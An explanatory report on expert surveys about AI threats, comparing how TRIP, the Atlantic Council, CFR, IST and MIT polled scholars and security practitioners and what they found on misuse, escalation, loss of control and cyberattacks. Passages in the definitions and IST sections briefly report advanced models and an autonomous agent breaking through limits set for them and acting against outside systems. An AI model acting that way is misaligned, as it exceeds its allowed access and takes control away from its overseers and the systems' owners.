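# What international relations scholars and national security practitioners say about AI threats: the survey evidence

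## What do polls of foreign policy and security experts about AI measure?

Polls of foreign policy and security experts about artificial intelligence (AI) measure how dangerous people who work on war, diplomacy and intelligence think the technology is, and which dangers they think matter most. AI researchers and technology executives have answered similar questions for years, but surveys of security experts are newer. When Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the answers of 111 US national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*, they knew of no earlier public data on that community's views specifically. They ran the survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank.

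A poll like this measures what certain people believed about a question, as it was worded, in a particular month. It does not measure the danger itself, even when the answer is a percentage. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) makes this point about the odds of human extinction that technology executives like to quote. Gunitsky explains that risk involves known distributions, as in a lottery, while uncertainty means there are no past cases from which to build a distribution. AI catastrophes fall under uncertainty. An expert who answers "10 percent" is therefore reporting a degree of confidence, which can still be useful, depending on who is confident and why.

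### Who answers, and why anyone asks them

International relations (IR) scholars are university academics who teach or study politics across national borders. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, polls them two or three times a year. TRIP's *Snap Poll Methodology* includes specialists in terrorism or human rights only if their work has an international side, and excludes people who mainly study one country.

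National security practitioners are current or former officials, officers and advisers who work on defence, intelligence, diplomacy, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction. "Foreign policy expert" is a looser label, which think tanks give to whoever answers their surveys, including analysts, academics, officials and business people. One example is a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank with a large membership. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report that, among respondents who gave their field, 28 percent worked mainly in international relations or security studies and 17 percent in AI or computer science research. The CFR group therefore includes some AI researchers, which blurs any comparison between "the foreign policy experts" and "the AI researchers".

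Machine learning researchers and foreign policy and security experts do very different work from day to day. The researchers, meaning people who publish technical research on AI, train models, test them and try to explain why they fail. International relations scholars draw on past wars and crises and on theories of why states fight or hold back. Practitioners write threat assessments, plan operations and sit on committees where several government departments have to agree. When asked about AI and biological weapons, a machine learning researcher will probably think about what information a user could get from a model. A practitioner is more likely to wonder which group would want such a weapon, whether that group could grow and spread the agent, and who in government would notice.

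These experts are worth polling for their power as well as their knowledge of adversaries, crises and institutions. In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many conflicts come less from real clashes of interest than from how leaders perceive their situation and each other. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues extend this argument to AI, where officials' beliefs have effects whether or not they are true. An official who overrates a system may rely on it too heavily, and one who underrates it may leave a gap in the country's defences.

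These two reasons lead to different readings of the same number. The answers can be read as forecasts, in which case it matters whether the respondents know enough to be right. They can also be read as evidence about the people who will make decisions, and then even a badly mistaken answer helps explain what a government may do next. Practitioners' answers can be read both ways. Few IR scholars make such decisions, so the case for polling them rests almost wholly on their expertise, which may be thin on AI. Gunitsky has seen almost nobody in the field ask what a threat to the whole species would do to world politics. In the CFR survey, 73 percent of those who described themselves claimed good or deep knowledge of international relations or global governance, and 39 percent claimed as much for technical developments in AI.

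The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had a further motive for its survey, which is part of its *AI Risk Barometer* programme. The programme's project page includes a quotation lamenting that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about risk. IST polled only the security side, so its survey cannot test that claim, though it may well be true.

### Three kinds of danger

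Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI. For example, a criminal gang without skilled programmers might use a model to find a flaw in a water company's software and write the attack, then demand a ransom. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 AI experts, misuse includes cyberattacks and weapons, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and fraud. IST used the word more narrowly. Its questionnaire had an option called "adversarial misuse", with biological and cyber weapons as the examples, and a separate option for automated disinformation. Both count as misuse in this report, so a respondent could pick misuse twice in a top-three question.

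Escalation risk is the chance that a crisis between states grows into a war, or a war into a larger one. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire for its survey, describes it as "miscalculation, crisis instability, or conflict expansion". For example, two navies might meet in a narrow strait, one of them with fast, accurate software that tracks the other's ships and recommends when to fire. Because the software is fast, that navy's admiral feels obliged to act within two minutes, before the foreign ministries have spoken. The risk of escalation rises even though no one has misused the software and it has not malfunctioned.

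Loss of control means AI systems acting in ways that humans cannot direct, correct or stop. It can happen suddenly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe small-scale examples from July and August 2026, when several advanced models working with some autonomy broke through the limits people had set for them and took action against real computer systems. It can also happen gradually, as when a ministry hands one task after another to AI until no one on the staff can do the work or spot a mistake. IST asked about the probability that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years, and separately included humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems in its list of threats, so a respondent could take one form seriously without worrying about the other.

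Some cases fall under more than one heading, and the most important is nuclear. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn, direct and restrain nuclear forces. Suppose that during a standoff one state uses AI to combine its satellite and radar data, and the system falsely reports a missile launch. The officers on duty have only minutes to respond. They cannot see how the system produced the warning, and they tend to trust it over their own doubts, a habit known as automation bias. The president sends bombers into the air, and the other side sees them.

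This is clearly escalation. It is also loss of control in a broad sense, because the people in charge could not correct the system in time. Someone who uses that term only for machines that pursue their own goals would call it an ordinary malfunction. If the enemy had fed false data to the sensors, it would also be misuse.

The CFR survey lists autonomous weapons acting without adequate human control among four possible sources of escalation risk, along with "misinterpretation of AI-generated signals during a crisis." A respondent whose main worry is control would therefore register it, on that question, as a worry about war. Adding up everyone who "fears loss of control" across several surveys would combine answers that measure different things.

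### Three ways of choosing respondents

TRIP tries to contact the entire IR profession. Its staff use university websites and CVs to decide who counts as an IR scholar, and they keep the list up to date. The *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covers a March 2026 poll about the war with Iran, which had no question on AI. TRIP contacted 6,088 scholars in the United States, and 949 of them, or 15.6 percent, responded. Because the list also describes the scholars who did not respond, respondents can be compared with the whole profession. Women make up 34 percent of the profession and 30 percent of respondents, while the mix of university types is almost the same in both groups. The list does not record opinions, however, so nobody can check whether the scholars who did not respond think differently. By the counts in TRIP's *Snap Polls*, the response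 rate fell from a third in January 2015 to about a seventh in June 2025.

CFR invited its own individual and corporate members and the institutes in an international network it runs. A membership list clearly defines who can be invited, but who is on it depends on factors such as seniority, location or money. Of the CFR respondents who gave these details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were sixty-five or older. Brandt and Segal present the results as expert expectations and do not claim that the sample is representative. They report the number of responses but not the number of invitations, so there is no response rate to compare with TRIP's.

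IST staff wrote to people they knew or could reach, then asked them for more names, a method called snowball recruitment. This is reasonable because no public register of intelligence officers and nuclear planners exists, but it produces a convenience sample, whose answers do not represent any wider population. IST sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed surveys, a response rate of 32 percent, twice that of TRIP. The higher rate does not by itself make the sample more representative, because it measures how many of the invited people answered, not how they were chosen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people who already regard AI as an important issue are likely to be overrepresented.

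### How the form of a question shapes the answer

The most quotable results come from rankings. IST asked practitioners to choose the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, and the headline figure for each threat is the share of respondents who put it in their top three. Rankings are useful when respondents would otherwise call everything important. But they don't show how much more serious respondents consider the first threat than the second, and respondents can't choose a threat that the survey designers left off the list.

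Rating questions ask respondents to score each item on a scale, such as one ("not concerned") to five ("extremely concerned"). The answers show how strongly respondents feel about each item, but they may not put the items in order, because a respondent can give every item a five.

A probability is only as exact as the event it refers to. IST asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. For the MIT panel, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society on a comparable scale, and the deadline was 2030. An expert could give very different probabilities for the two without being inconsistent. CFR mostly avoided numbers and offered answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or asked whether AI makes a conflict more or less likely. An answer of "more likely" gives the direction of the change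 but not its size, which could be a rise from 1 percent to 2 or from 10 to 50.

In other questions, experts accept or reject a statement, for example that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their answers are useful for finding common ground but reveal little about what they would give up for these positions, since agreeing requires no sacrifice.

An invented example shows how much the format can matter. An official holds the beliefs below about the next ten years. The last column is her rating of how bad each event would be if it happened.

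| Danger | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Chance times deaths | Severity, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3 |
| Escalation | 5% | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 0.1% | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 5 |

If the expert is asked to rank the threats, she puts misuse first, whether she ranks them by likelihood or by likelihood times deaths. If she is asked how severe each would be, the order reverses and loss of control comes first. If she is asked whether each is a serious danger, she says yes to all three. A newspaper could report from these answers that security experts fear misuse most, or that they fear loss of control most, even though her views never changed.

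The example also shows how easily the ranking can change. If she raised her estimate of the probability of loss of control from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the product in that row would be 20,000, and loss of control would rank above misuse. Few people can say confidently which of the two estimates is right.

Some surveys combine formats. In MIT's survey, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so that a severe but unlikely event did not get the highest rating for its severity alone. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own over several rounds.

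### The main polls

The table lists the latest TRIP poll and the main surveys of foreign policy and security experts, including the yearly survey behind *Global Foresight 2036*, from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The last two rows, the MIT study and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) by Katja Grace and colleagues, are surveys of AI specialists. The MIT panel included policymakers and corporate risk managers as well as researchers.

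| Poll | Date | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, for TRIP | March 2026 | 949 IR scholars in the US |
| Atlantic Council | November–December 2025 | 447 geostrategists and foresight practitioners from 72 countries |
| Brandt and Segal, for CFR | April–June 2026 | 362 responses from foreign policy experts, mostly in North America |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for IST | April–July 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners and experts |
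| MIT | published June 2026 | 272 international AI experts |
| Grace and colleagues | published October 2025 | 2,778 published AI researchers |

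## How do scholars and think-tank analysts rate AI among the world's dangers?

Nobody knows how university scholars of international relations rate the dangers of AI, because the project with the best list of these scholars has asked them very little about it. Two think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), have surveyed their own contacts and members about AI. Most of the Atlantic Council's respondents expect AI to do more good than harm in world affairs. CFR's respondents are more pessimistic, and much of their worry is about governments falling behind and AI companies gaining power.

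### University scholars

TRIP's list covers only people in political science departments and policy schools. This matters for AI because the list would normally exclude a computer scientist who works on arms control or a historian of nuclear strategy. The list has more than doubled, from 2,805 names at the first snap poll in March 2014 to 6,088 in March 2026.

TRIP could use a short snap poll to collect hundreds of scholars' views on an AI incident within a week. The United States and Israel began their air attacks on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues polled scholars about the war from 3 to 5 March. But TRIP can't run snap polls too often. In July 2024 it sent out an election poll four days after closing another one, and the response rate fell from 14 percent to 7.5 percent.

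None of the 24 snap polls has AI as its stated topic. The topics follow the news and have included Ukraine, the Iran nuclear deal, the Zika virus and FIFA. A poll on another topic could still include a question about AI. But the reports on the summer 2023 and March 2026 polls print all the questions, and none is about AI.

The omission in 2023 is more surprising, because the survey took place about seven months after the release of ChatGPT. *TRIP Snap Poll 18 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Gillooly and colleagues, 2023) lists the questions put to 701 scholars that summer. They covered the mutiny of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, the US debt ceiling, the treatment of asylum seekers, and even whether gun violence would make it harder for the United States to attract industry trade shows.

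The published data also don't show which scholars specialize in AI. Respondents choose their main research area from a list of about twenty, which has entries for religion and global health but none for technology. Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues report that in March 2026, 26 percent chose international security and 7 percent chose "other". Someone who studies AI and nuclear deterrence could be in either group.

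TRIP already uses a kind of question that would suit AI well. In the Iran poll, it asked scholars to put their political views aside and say whether the US attack would make certain events more or less likely. Eighty-nine percent thought it would make terrorist attacks against the United States or its allies more likely over the next year, and 56 percent thought it would make nuclear proliferation more likely over the next five. Researchers could ask the same 6,088 people the same question about the use of AI in missile warning. Answers on partisan topics such as regulation would still need careful reading, because 63 percent of the scholars who answered in March 2026 were Democrats and 3 percent were Republicans.

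TRIP has also surveyed senior US officials three times, most recently in 2022. *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey sent to 3,579 people who had worked on security, trade or development under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Only 291 (8 percent) responded, and about half of those had worked on security. They chose the three most important foreign policy issues facing the United States from a list of twelve, plus "other". AI was not on the list, which is less surprising than its omission the following summer because this survey opened on 2 November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

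Just before AI became an everyday political subject, 74 percent of these former security officials chose the rising power of China, 44 percent chose climate change, and 40 percent chose political instability inside the United States. Cybersecurity, the closest item to AI, got 34 percent. Only 7 percent chose the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but this is unlikely to mean that they thought nuclear proliferation a small matter. They had only three choices, and most of them used one on China. AI was not on the list, and if it had been, a low score would have been just as hard to interpret.

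In the same survey, Avey and colleagues asked officials whether China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. About half could answer yes, no or "do not know", and 7 percent said yes while 75 percent said no. The other half gave a probability from 0 to 100. Only 3 percent of them gave zero, and 73 percent put the chance at 10 or higher. An official who answers "no" may therefore still think the danger is large enough to plan for. Many of the worst things people fear from AI are similarly unlikely, so a yes-or-no question would miss most of the worry about them.

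In a survey by Avey and colleagues, 89 percent of the officials said university scholars should contribute to policy by creating new knowledge for policymakers. Nobody can yet tell these officials what the profession as a whole thinks about AI.

### The Atlantic Council's yearly forecasts

The Atlantic Council surveys people in its network each autumn about the next ten years. The first survey, in late 2022, covered 167 strategists and foresight practitioners, whose answers appeared in the Council's *Global Foresight 2023* (2023). The latest ran from 14 November to 5 December 2025. Its 447 respondents came from 72 countries, but just over half were US citizens. The Council lists 231 Americans, four Indians, two Japanese, one Chinese citizen and no Russians. About three quarters of the respondents were men, and a similar share were over fifty.

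Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 58 percent of respondents, a mostly older foreign policy group surveyed a year ago, expected the world to have artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. The survey defined AGI as a system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". This definition is demanding, since a machine that outdid people at nearly everything would still fall short of it. AGI would affect almost everything the respondents work on.

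Fifty-six percent of respondents thought AI would be good for global affairs over the decade, and 32 percent thought it would be bad. Aylward and colleagues note that they were more optimistic than the American public.

The question was about AI's effect "on balance", which limits what the answers can show about danger. A respondent who expects AI to speed up medicine and make poor countries richer could answer that it will be good on balance, even if she also sees a one-in-twenty chance that it contributes to a catastrophe. A colleague who sees no chance of catastrophe could give the same answer. The 56 percent could include many people who see such a risk or almost none.

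Another result suggests that some of the optimists had serious dangers in mind. *450 "Experts" Predict What The World Will Be Like In 2036*, by James Felton of the science site IFLScience, reports that 73 percent expected AI to make lethal decisions on the battlefield with no human involved. Since 56 percent thought AI would be good on balance, at least 29 percent must have believed both. We can't tell from the percentages whether they thought such weapons would be accurate and spare civilians, or disliked the prospect but thought AI's benefits elsewhere were greater.

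More than 40 percent of the respondents also expected another world war by 2036, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. When Aylward and colleagues asked those who expected such a war where it would start, 43 percent named Taiwan or the East and South China Seas and 25 percent named Eastern Europe. The question did not ask about causes, so the expectation of war should not be counted as a worry about AI.

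### How the Atlantic Council's answers have changed

The published comparisons on AI begin with the November 2023 survey, which *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024) describes. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) gives the next year's results. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the published findings.

| Survey | Respondents | AI good for global affairs | AI bad for global affairs | Job losses and disruption from technology are the top threat to prosperity | Cooperation will grow most in technology governance |
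|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 288 | 51% | 38% | – | 14% |
| November–December 2024 | 357 | 58% | 29% | 6% | – |
| November–December 2025 | 447 | 56% | 32% | 14% | 20% |

Aylward and colleagues highlight the three-point rise in negative views in the latest survey. With groups of this size, a change that small could easily come from chance, even if the Council had drawn its respondents at random. The seven-point rise in optimism between 2023 and 2024 is a borderline case. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the increase from 6 to 14 percent in the column on job losses, though a change in who responded might.

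Respondents' views of AI differ more by age than by survey year. In November 2023, Aylward and colleagues found that 56 percent of respondents over fifty expected AI to have good effects and 33 percent expected bad ones, compared with 39 percent and 52 percent of those under fifty. About two thirds of that year's respondents were over fifty. If the two age groups had been equally large, about 48 percent of all respondents would have expected good effects and 43 percent bad ones, so optimists would not have been a majority. In the latest survey, about three quarters of respondents were over fifty.

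Nobody knows why the age groups differ. Aylward and colleagues suggest that people who grew up with digital technology may see its dangers better, or that junior staff may fear for their own jobs. The gaps by gender and sector were smaller. Men leaned towards optimism, 53 percent to 36, while women split evenly at 44 percent each. People in the private sector were much more positive than everyone else.

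The question about prosperity is the only one in the series whose published results compare a harm from AI with other global dangers. It asked respondents to choose the single biggest threat to global prosperity over the next decade. In late 2025, 30 percent chose war between major powers, 17 percent chose climate change, 14 percent chose job losses and economic disruption from technology such as AI, and 5 percent chose a decline in trade. AI has come close to climate change, which led in the two previous surveys. But the AI answer covered only economic harm, so respondents worried about engineered viruses or AI escaping human control would have had no reason to choose it.

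The Council's own nuclear questions show that the choice of listed answers can affect survey results. In 2022, respondents who expected someone to use a nuclear weapon could choose "other state or a non-state actor", and 3 percent did. In 2023 the Council offered "terrorist group" as a separate answer, and 20 percent chose it. Aylward and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of the increase. Concern about a danger from AI could likewise go unrecorded if the survey doesn't list that danger as a separate answer.

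Those nuclear answers also vary widely from year to year. The share expecting somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years rose from 37 percent in 2023 to 48 percent in 2024, then fell to 22 percent in 2025. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East changed over that time, but the world's nuclear arsenals did not change nearly enough to justify such a fall. Foreign policy experts have thought about nuclear war for eighty years, and their ten-year forecasts about it can still halve within a year, so their forecasts about AI deserve at least as much caution.

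By late 2025, technology governance had overtaken climate change, by 20 percent to 19, as the field where respondents expected cooperation to grow most. Two years earlier, climate change had led by 49 percent to 14. Most of this change came from lower expectations for climate cooperation, which lost 30 points while technology gained six, so the last column of the table is weaker evidence than it looks of growing confidence that states will agree on rules for technology. In 2023, respondents under fifty chose technology governance far more often than older respondents, by 24 percent to 9. Aylward and colleagues took this as a sign of younger respondents' greater concern about AI, but it could equally be a sign of hope, because the question asked what respondents expected to happen.

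### What CFR asks

In CFR's yearly Preventive Priorities Survey, experts judge how likely various conflicts are to break out or get worse in the coming year and how much they would affect US interests. More than 600 American foreign policy experts took part in the latest edition. AI is not among the leading worries named in the headline of CFR's announcement, which begins *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*.

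The experts judge conflict scenarios over a one-year horizon, so AI can appear only as part of a scenario, such as the tool behind a cyberattack. A slow change, such as a ministry's growing dependence on software it does not understand, has no obvious place in such a survey, even if it is dangerous.

CFR's separate survey on AI, which ran from 30 April to 16 June 2026, asks about 2035 and covers slow changes as well. Respondents first made two forecasts about AI and said how confident they were. They then judged which events would change those forecasts, answered a set of policy questions and described themselves. Brandt and Segal received 362 responses, but 119 people, about a third, stopped before the policy questions. About 237 people answered those questions, which include everything on institutions and the power of companies.

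Only 232 respondents stated a field, and 28 percent of them, about 65 people, were in international relations or security studies. Some of these 65 probably work at think tanks or in government rather than in academia, since only 22 percent of respondents worked in universities or research institutions. Even a random sample of 65 would have a margin of error of about twelve percentage points. Brandt and Segal report some answers by age but none by field, so nobody outside CFR can check whether these 65 differed from the rest. The private sector employed the largest share of respondents, 43 percent, including 10 percent who worked for AI labs or the companies that build their infrastructure.

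### Rules and institutions

Respondents forecast AI governance by moving a slider on a scale from 0 to 100. One end meant that all major countries follow common AI rules with ways to enforce them, and the other meant that each has its own competing system. In Brandt and Segal's charts, where a higher score means more coherent rules, the median answer was 29. More than 80 percent of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52 percent gave one below 30.

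Respondents came closer to agreement on this question than on any other in the survey, but it is easy to read too much into their answers. The top of the scale is coherent governance, which states have rarely achieved in any field. Even the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons would not score 100, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. A respondent who gives AI a 29 might think the world is heading for disaster, or might only think that AI will be about as badly governed as most things. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, prefer the first interpretation and write that governance "is failing", which is a stronger claim than the question can support.

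The results on domestic institutions are harder to dismiss. CFR asked how well regulators, courts and civic bodies in different countries will have kept up with AI by 2035, with answers from "badly lagging" to "broadly keeping pace". Only 5 percent thought they would keep pace. That is a modest standard, met by having things like regulators that understand the systems they oversee and courts that can decide who pays when a system causes harm, as governments do in aviation and medicine.

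More than 70 percent of respondents thought a binding international treaty would make AI governance more coherent, which is close to true by definition. The same share thought a serious AI accident would do so, and only 9 percent thought an accident would make little difference. Forty-four percent expected protests against AI to make governance more coherent, while 53 percent thought a conflict between the United States and China would split it further.

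Respondents also thought an agreement between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding global rules. The prospects for global AI governance therefore depend heavily on relations between the two countries. This conclusion is familiar to people who study world politics, and it would be much the same for trade or nuclear arms. Most respondents also thought that AI in military systems makes war between great powers more likely.

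### Who will build the most advanced AI?

The respondents disagreed about how many actors in 2035 will be able to build "frontier" AI, the most capable systems of the day. Forty-six percent leaned towards a world with two or three such actors, and 54 percent towards one with dozens. Brandt and Segal found only 10 percent between 40 and 60 on the scale, so an average would badly misrepresent the respondents' views.

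They suggest that the two camps hold different beliefs about how AI improves. One camp may expect AI to keep following scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models get better as developers add data, computing power and size. If it does, the best models will stay so expensive that few organisations can afford them. The other camp may expect new methods or chips to make advanced models small and cheap. This dispute is about AI engineering, which most of the respondents did not claim to know well.

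Responses again differed by age. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected a few actors to dominate, compared with 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 percent of those 65 and over. The oldest group was also the largest, and without it about 57 percent of respondents would have expected a few actors to dominate, reversing the lean that CFR reported. Very few respondents were under 35.

The disagreement affects how to rank the dangers of AI. If dozens of states and private groups can build the most powerful systems, governments will have to worry about all of them, including the reckless and hostile ones. If only two or three can, misuse by outsiders becomes easier to prevent, and the main concern is how those two or three will use their advantage. Experts who disagree about how many will be able to build these systems can therefore fear different things, even if they agree on how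 dangerous AI is overall.

Some events would reduce one of these dangers and increase the other. More than 60 percent of respondents thought that a serious accident would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and a large majority thought it would also bring more coherent rules. Both could happen if, for example, governments responded with strict licences that only the largest developers could obtain. Similarly, 43 percent expected a binding treaty to lead to concentration. Brandt and Segal wonder whether these respondents were thinking of Cold War arms control, which tried to keep the number of nuclear powers small.

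### The power of AI companies

Three quarters of the CFR respondents expected AI to give non-state actors more leverage over states. CFR used "leverage" to mean independent economic, political or military power. Almost 70 percent chose AI labs and large technology firms when asked which non-state actors would gain most. The other options were armed groups, criminal networks, and a combined category of campaigners and expert communities.

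The companies were an easy choice among those alternatives, since they build the technology and own most of the computers. Choosing them does not show how much power respondents expect them to gain, or whether respondents object. The 75 percent is the stronger finding, because respondents could have said that AI would help states more, as many new technologies of war and surveillance have done.

Another question provides evidence that the respondents object to corporate power. It was about where the failure of institutions to keep up is most likely to cause instability, and one of its four listed answers was "regulatory capture by frontier AI firms", meaning that the firms gain control over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Brandt and Segal call this a top concern, along with job losses and the weakening of democracy. Those are three of the four listed answers, so calling them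 top concerns shows little more than that respondents worried less about the fourth, courts that cannot handle harm from AI. Brandt and Segal give no percentages for any of the answers.

According to Brandt and Segal, 68 percent of the survey's respondents expected AI's productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. Most of them seem to have had rich countries in mind, so this is better evidence of concern about inequality between nations than of concern about companies.

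Corporate power fits none of the three standard kinds of danger. Suppose a country's tax office, health service and intelligence agency all come to depend on one company's models, which work well and do what the company's engineers want. When parliament decides to regulate AI, its committee has no staff who understand the systems, so it borrows some from the company, and the resulting law suits the company. This is hardly misuse, since nobody has attacked anyone, and no crisis between states has grown worse. Humans still control the systems, but those people are unelected and parliament can no longer easily overrule them.

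The case already harms self-government, and a survey that asks only about misuse, war and machines out of control would miss that harm. The case could also turn into one of the standard dangers. It would become misuse if the company's managers used their models to blackmail members of parliament, or a gradual loss of control if the tax office handed over so many decisions that neither it nor the company could take them back.

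Brandt and Segal argue that the shift has begun. They point to the Group of Seven summit in the French Alps in June 2026, where the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Mistral and other AI companies joined the heads of government. The invitation suggests that the governments thought they needed the companies there, but it is weak evidence that the companies have power over governments, since leaders also invite people whose cooperation they hope to get while giving little in return.

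The Atlantic Council's younger staff raised a related worry when they listed "private firms going to war" among six overlooked developments that could matter greatly. The Atlantic Council cites histories of privateers and of the East India Company, and a Reuters report that Elon Musk ordered a shutdown of Starlink, his satellite internet service, while Ukraine was retaking territory from Russia. A government that relied on a private AI model to find targets or read intercepted messages would be exposed to the same kind of decision.

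## Which AI threats do national security practitioners put first?

US national security practitioners put deliberate misuse of AI first, such as using it to make biological or cyber weapons. In the IST survey, 72 percent ranked such misuse among the three greatest AI threats to the country's security, and 51 percent ranked disinformation among them. Those who answered the detailed questions on cyberattacks mostly expect AI to speed up familiar attacks on badly defended targets. Across the whole survey, respondents named slow response as the largest gap in the country's defences.

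### Who took part

IST staff wrote the questionnaire between January and March 2026, with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions. They collected the 111 responses from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes, and anyone who finished could claim $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues accept that some of them may have said what they thought was expected, but doubt that this changed the overall results much.

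Eighty-seven percent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47 percent have served in the Department of Defense, 36 percent in the State Department and 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The group includes former under secretaries and retired generals.

They are also unusually involved with AI. Ninety-three percent had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55 percent named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, compared with 16 percent each for intelligence and cybersecurity. The sample comes largely from the part of the security establishment that already works on AI, and a typical embassy officer or infantry colonel might rank the threats differently. Many will also have read the same reports and sat in the same meetings,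 so their 111 answers probably amount to far fewer independent judgments.

All respondents answered the general questions and those on warfare and policy. The sections on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons were optional. Only 42 people answered the cyberattack section and 25 the chemical and biological weapons section, so one person changing an answer would move a result by more than two percentage points in the first and about four in the second.

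### The ranking and how it works

After misuse and disinformation, two threats tied for third place, each chosen by 39 percent of respondents. One was security flaws in AI systems, which might let an enemy steal a model or corrupt its output. The other was the slow form of loss of control, in which people gradually hand over their agency to AI.

If every respondent chose three threats, the percentages for the whole list add up to 300. The four leading threats account for 201 of those points and all the others for 99. The shares for misuse and disinformation add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent of respondents must have chosen both.

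The 72 percent figure includes people who ranked misuse second or third, so it does not show how many put it first. For ranking questions, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also calculate a score that takes the order into account. A threat gets three points for a first place, two for a second, one for a third and none if it is unranked, and these points are averaged across all respondents. The score and the share can order threats differently. If 60 out of 100 people rank a threat third, it has a share of 60 percent and a score of 0.6. If 30 people rank another threat first and nobody else ranks it, it has a share of 30 percent and a score of 0.9.

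For the general threats, the published result is the share of respondents who chose each one. Misuse could therefore have a score anywhere from 0.72, if everyone who chose it put it third, to 2.16, if they all put it first. The range for disinformation is 0.51 to 1.53. Because the ranges overlap, disinformation could in theory have the higher score, but that would take an unusual pattern of answers.

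All respondents also saw the options in the same order, which may have helped those near the top of the list. This could have changed the ranking of options with similar support, but it probably does not explain a 21-point lead.

The date of the survey may matter more. Tkeshelashvili, quoted in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says the survey opened soon after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. It closed just before an autonomous AI agent broke into outside systems in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili is sure that such incidents would have influenced the results. The direction is harder to predict, because an agent that breaks out of its limits is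 a reason to fear loss of control but also shows what an attacker could do with the same model.

### Cyberattacks

The misuse option gave both biological and cyber weapons as examples, so the ranking can't show which kind of weapon respondents had in mind. The optional sections help, but fewer people answered them. IST describes the 42 who answered the cyber section as mostly cybersecurity experts, but only about 16 percent of the full sample named cybersecurity as a main area, so many of the 42 probably came from other fields.

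They rated five things that AI can help an attacker do:

| What AI helps an attacker do | Share rating it a critical risk |
|---|---|
| Find software flaws and turn them into attacks | 52% |
| Trick people into giving access (social engineering) | 35% |
| Study a target before attacking (reconnaissance) | 25% |
| Use novel attack techniques | 23% |
| Analyse content to automate threats | 10% |

National security practitioners rank the use of AI to find and exploit flaws first by a wide margin, and 90 percent rated it a critical or high risk. They rank novel techniques near the bottom. Many of their written comments also emphasize finding and exploiting flaws. One respondent predicted that AI will be "highly efficient at finding and exploiting the gaps endemic to most organizations."

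AI could do a lot of damage without any new technique. For example, when a software company releases a repair for a flaw in its product, attackers can compare the old and repaired versions to work out what the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Suppose this takes a skilled person two weeks, and a rural water company installs repairs once a month. The company is exposed for about half of each month. If AI cuts the attacker's work to an hour, the company is exposed for nearly the whole month, and far more people can attack it.

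When respondents ranked the main challenges from AI-driven attacks, 70 percent put attacks that move faster than defenders can respond in their top three, 68 percent included the lower barrier for unskilled attackers, and 57 percent included the number of attacks. Ninety-two percent said that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can already find software vulnerabilities on their own.

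The low rating for content analysis surprised Ritika Verma, who co-authored the survey. Mauro reports that she told the launch event that AI models are very good at it and that attackers already use them this way. The rating may be low partly because "content analysis for threat automation" could mean several things and is harder to picture than "find flaws and attack them."

Fifty-seven percent expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, yet 81 percent thought it very likely to improve every defensive capability on the list. Both can be true. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, but they must then repair them on thousands of machines, some of which can't be switched off, while an attacker needs only one machine that they missed. In the general part of the survey, 78 percent chose cybersecurity and defence capabilities as an area where AI could most benefit national security, making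 it the most common choice.

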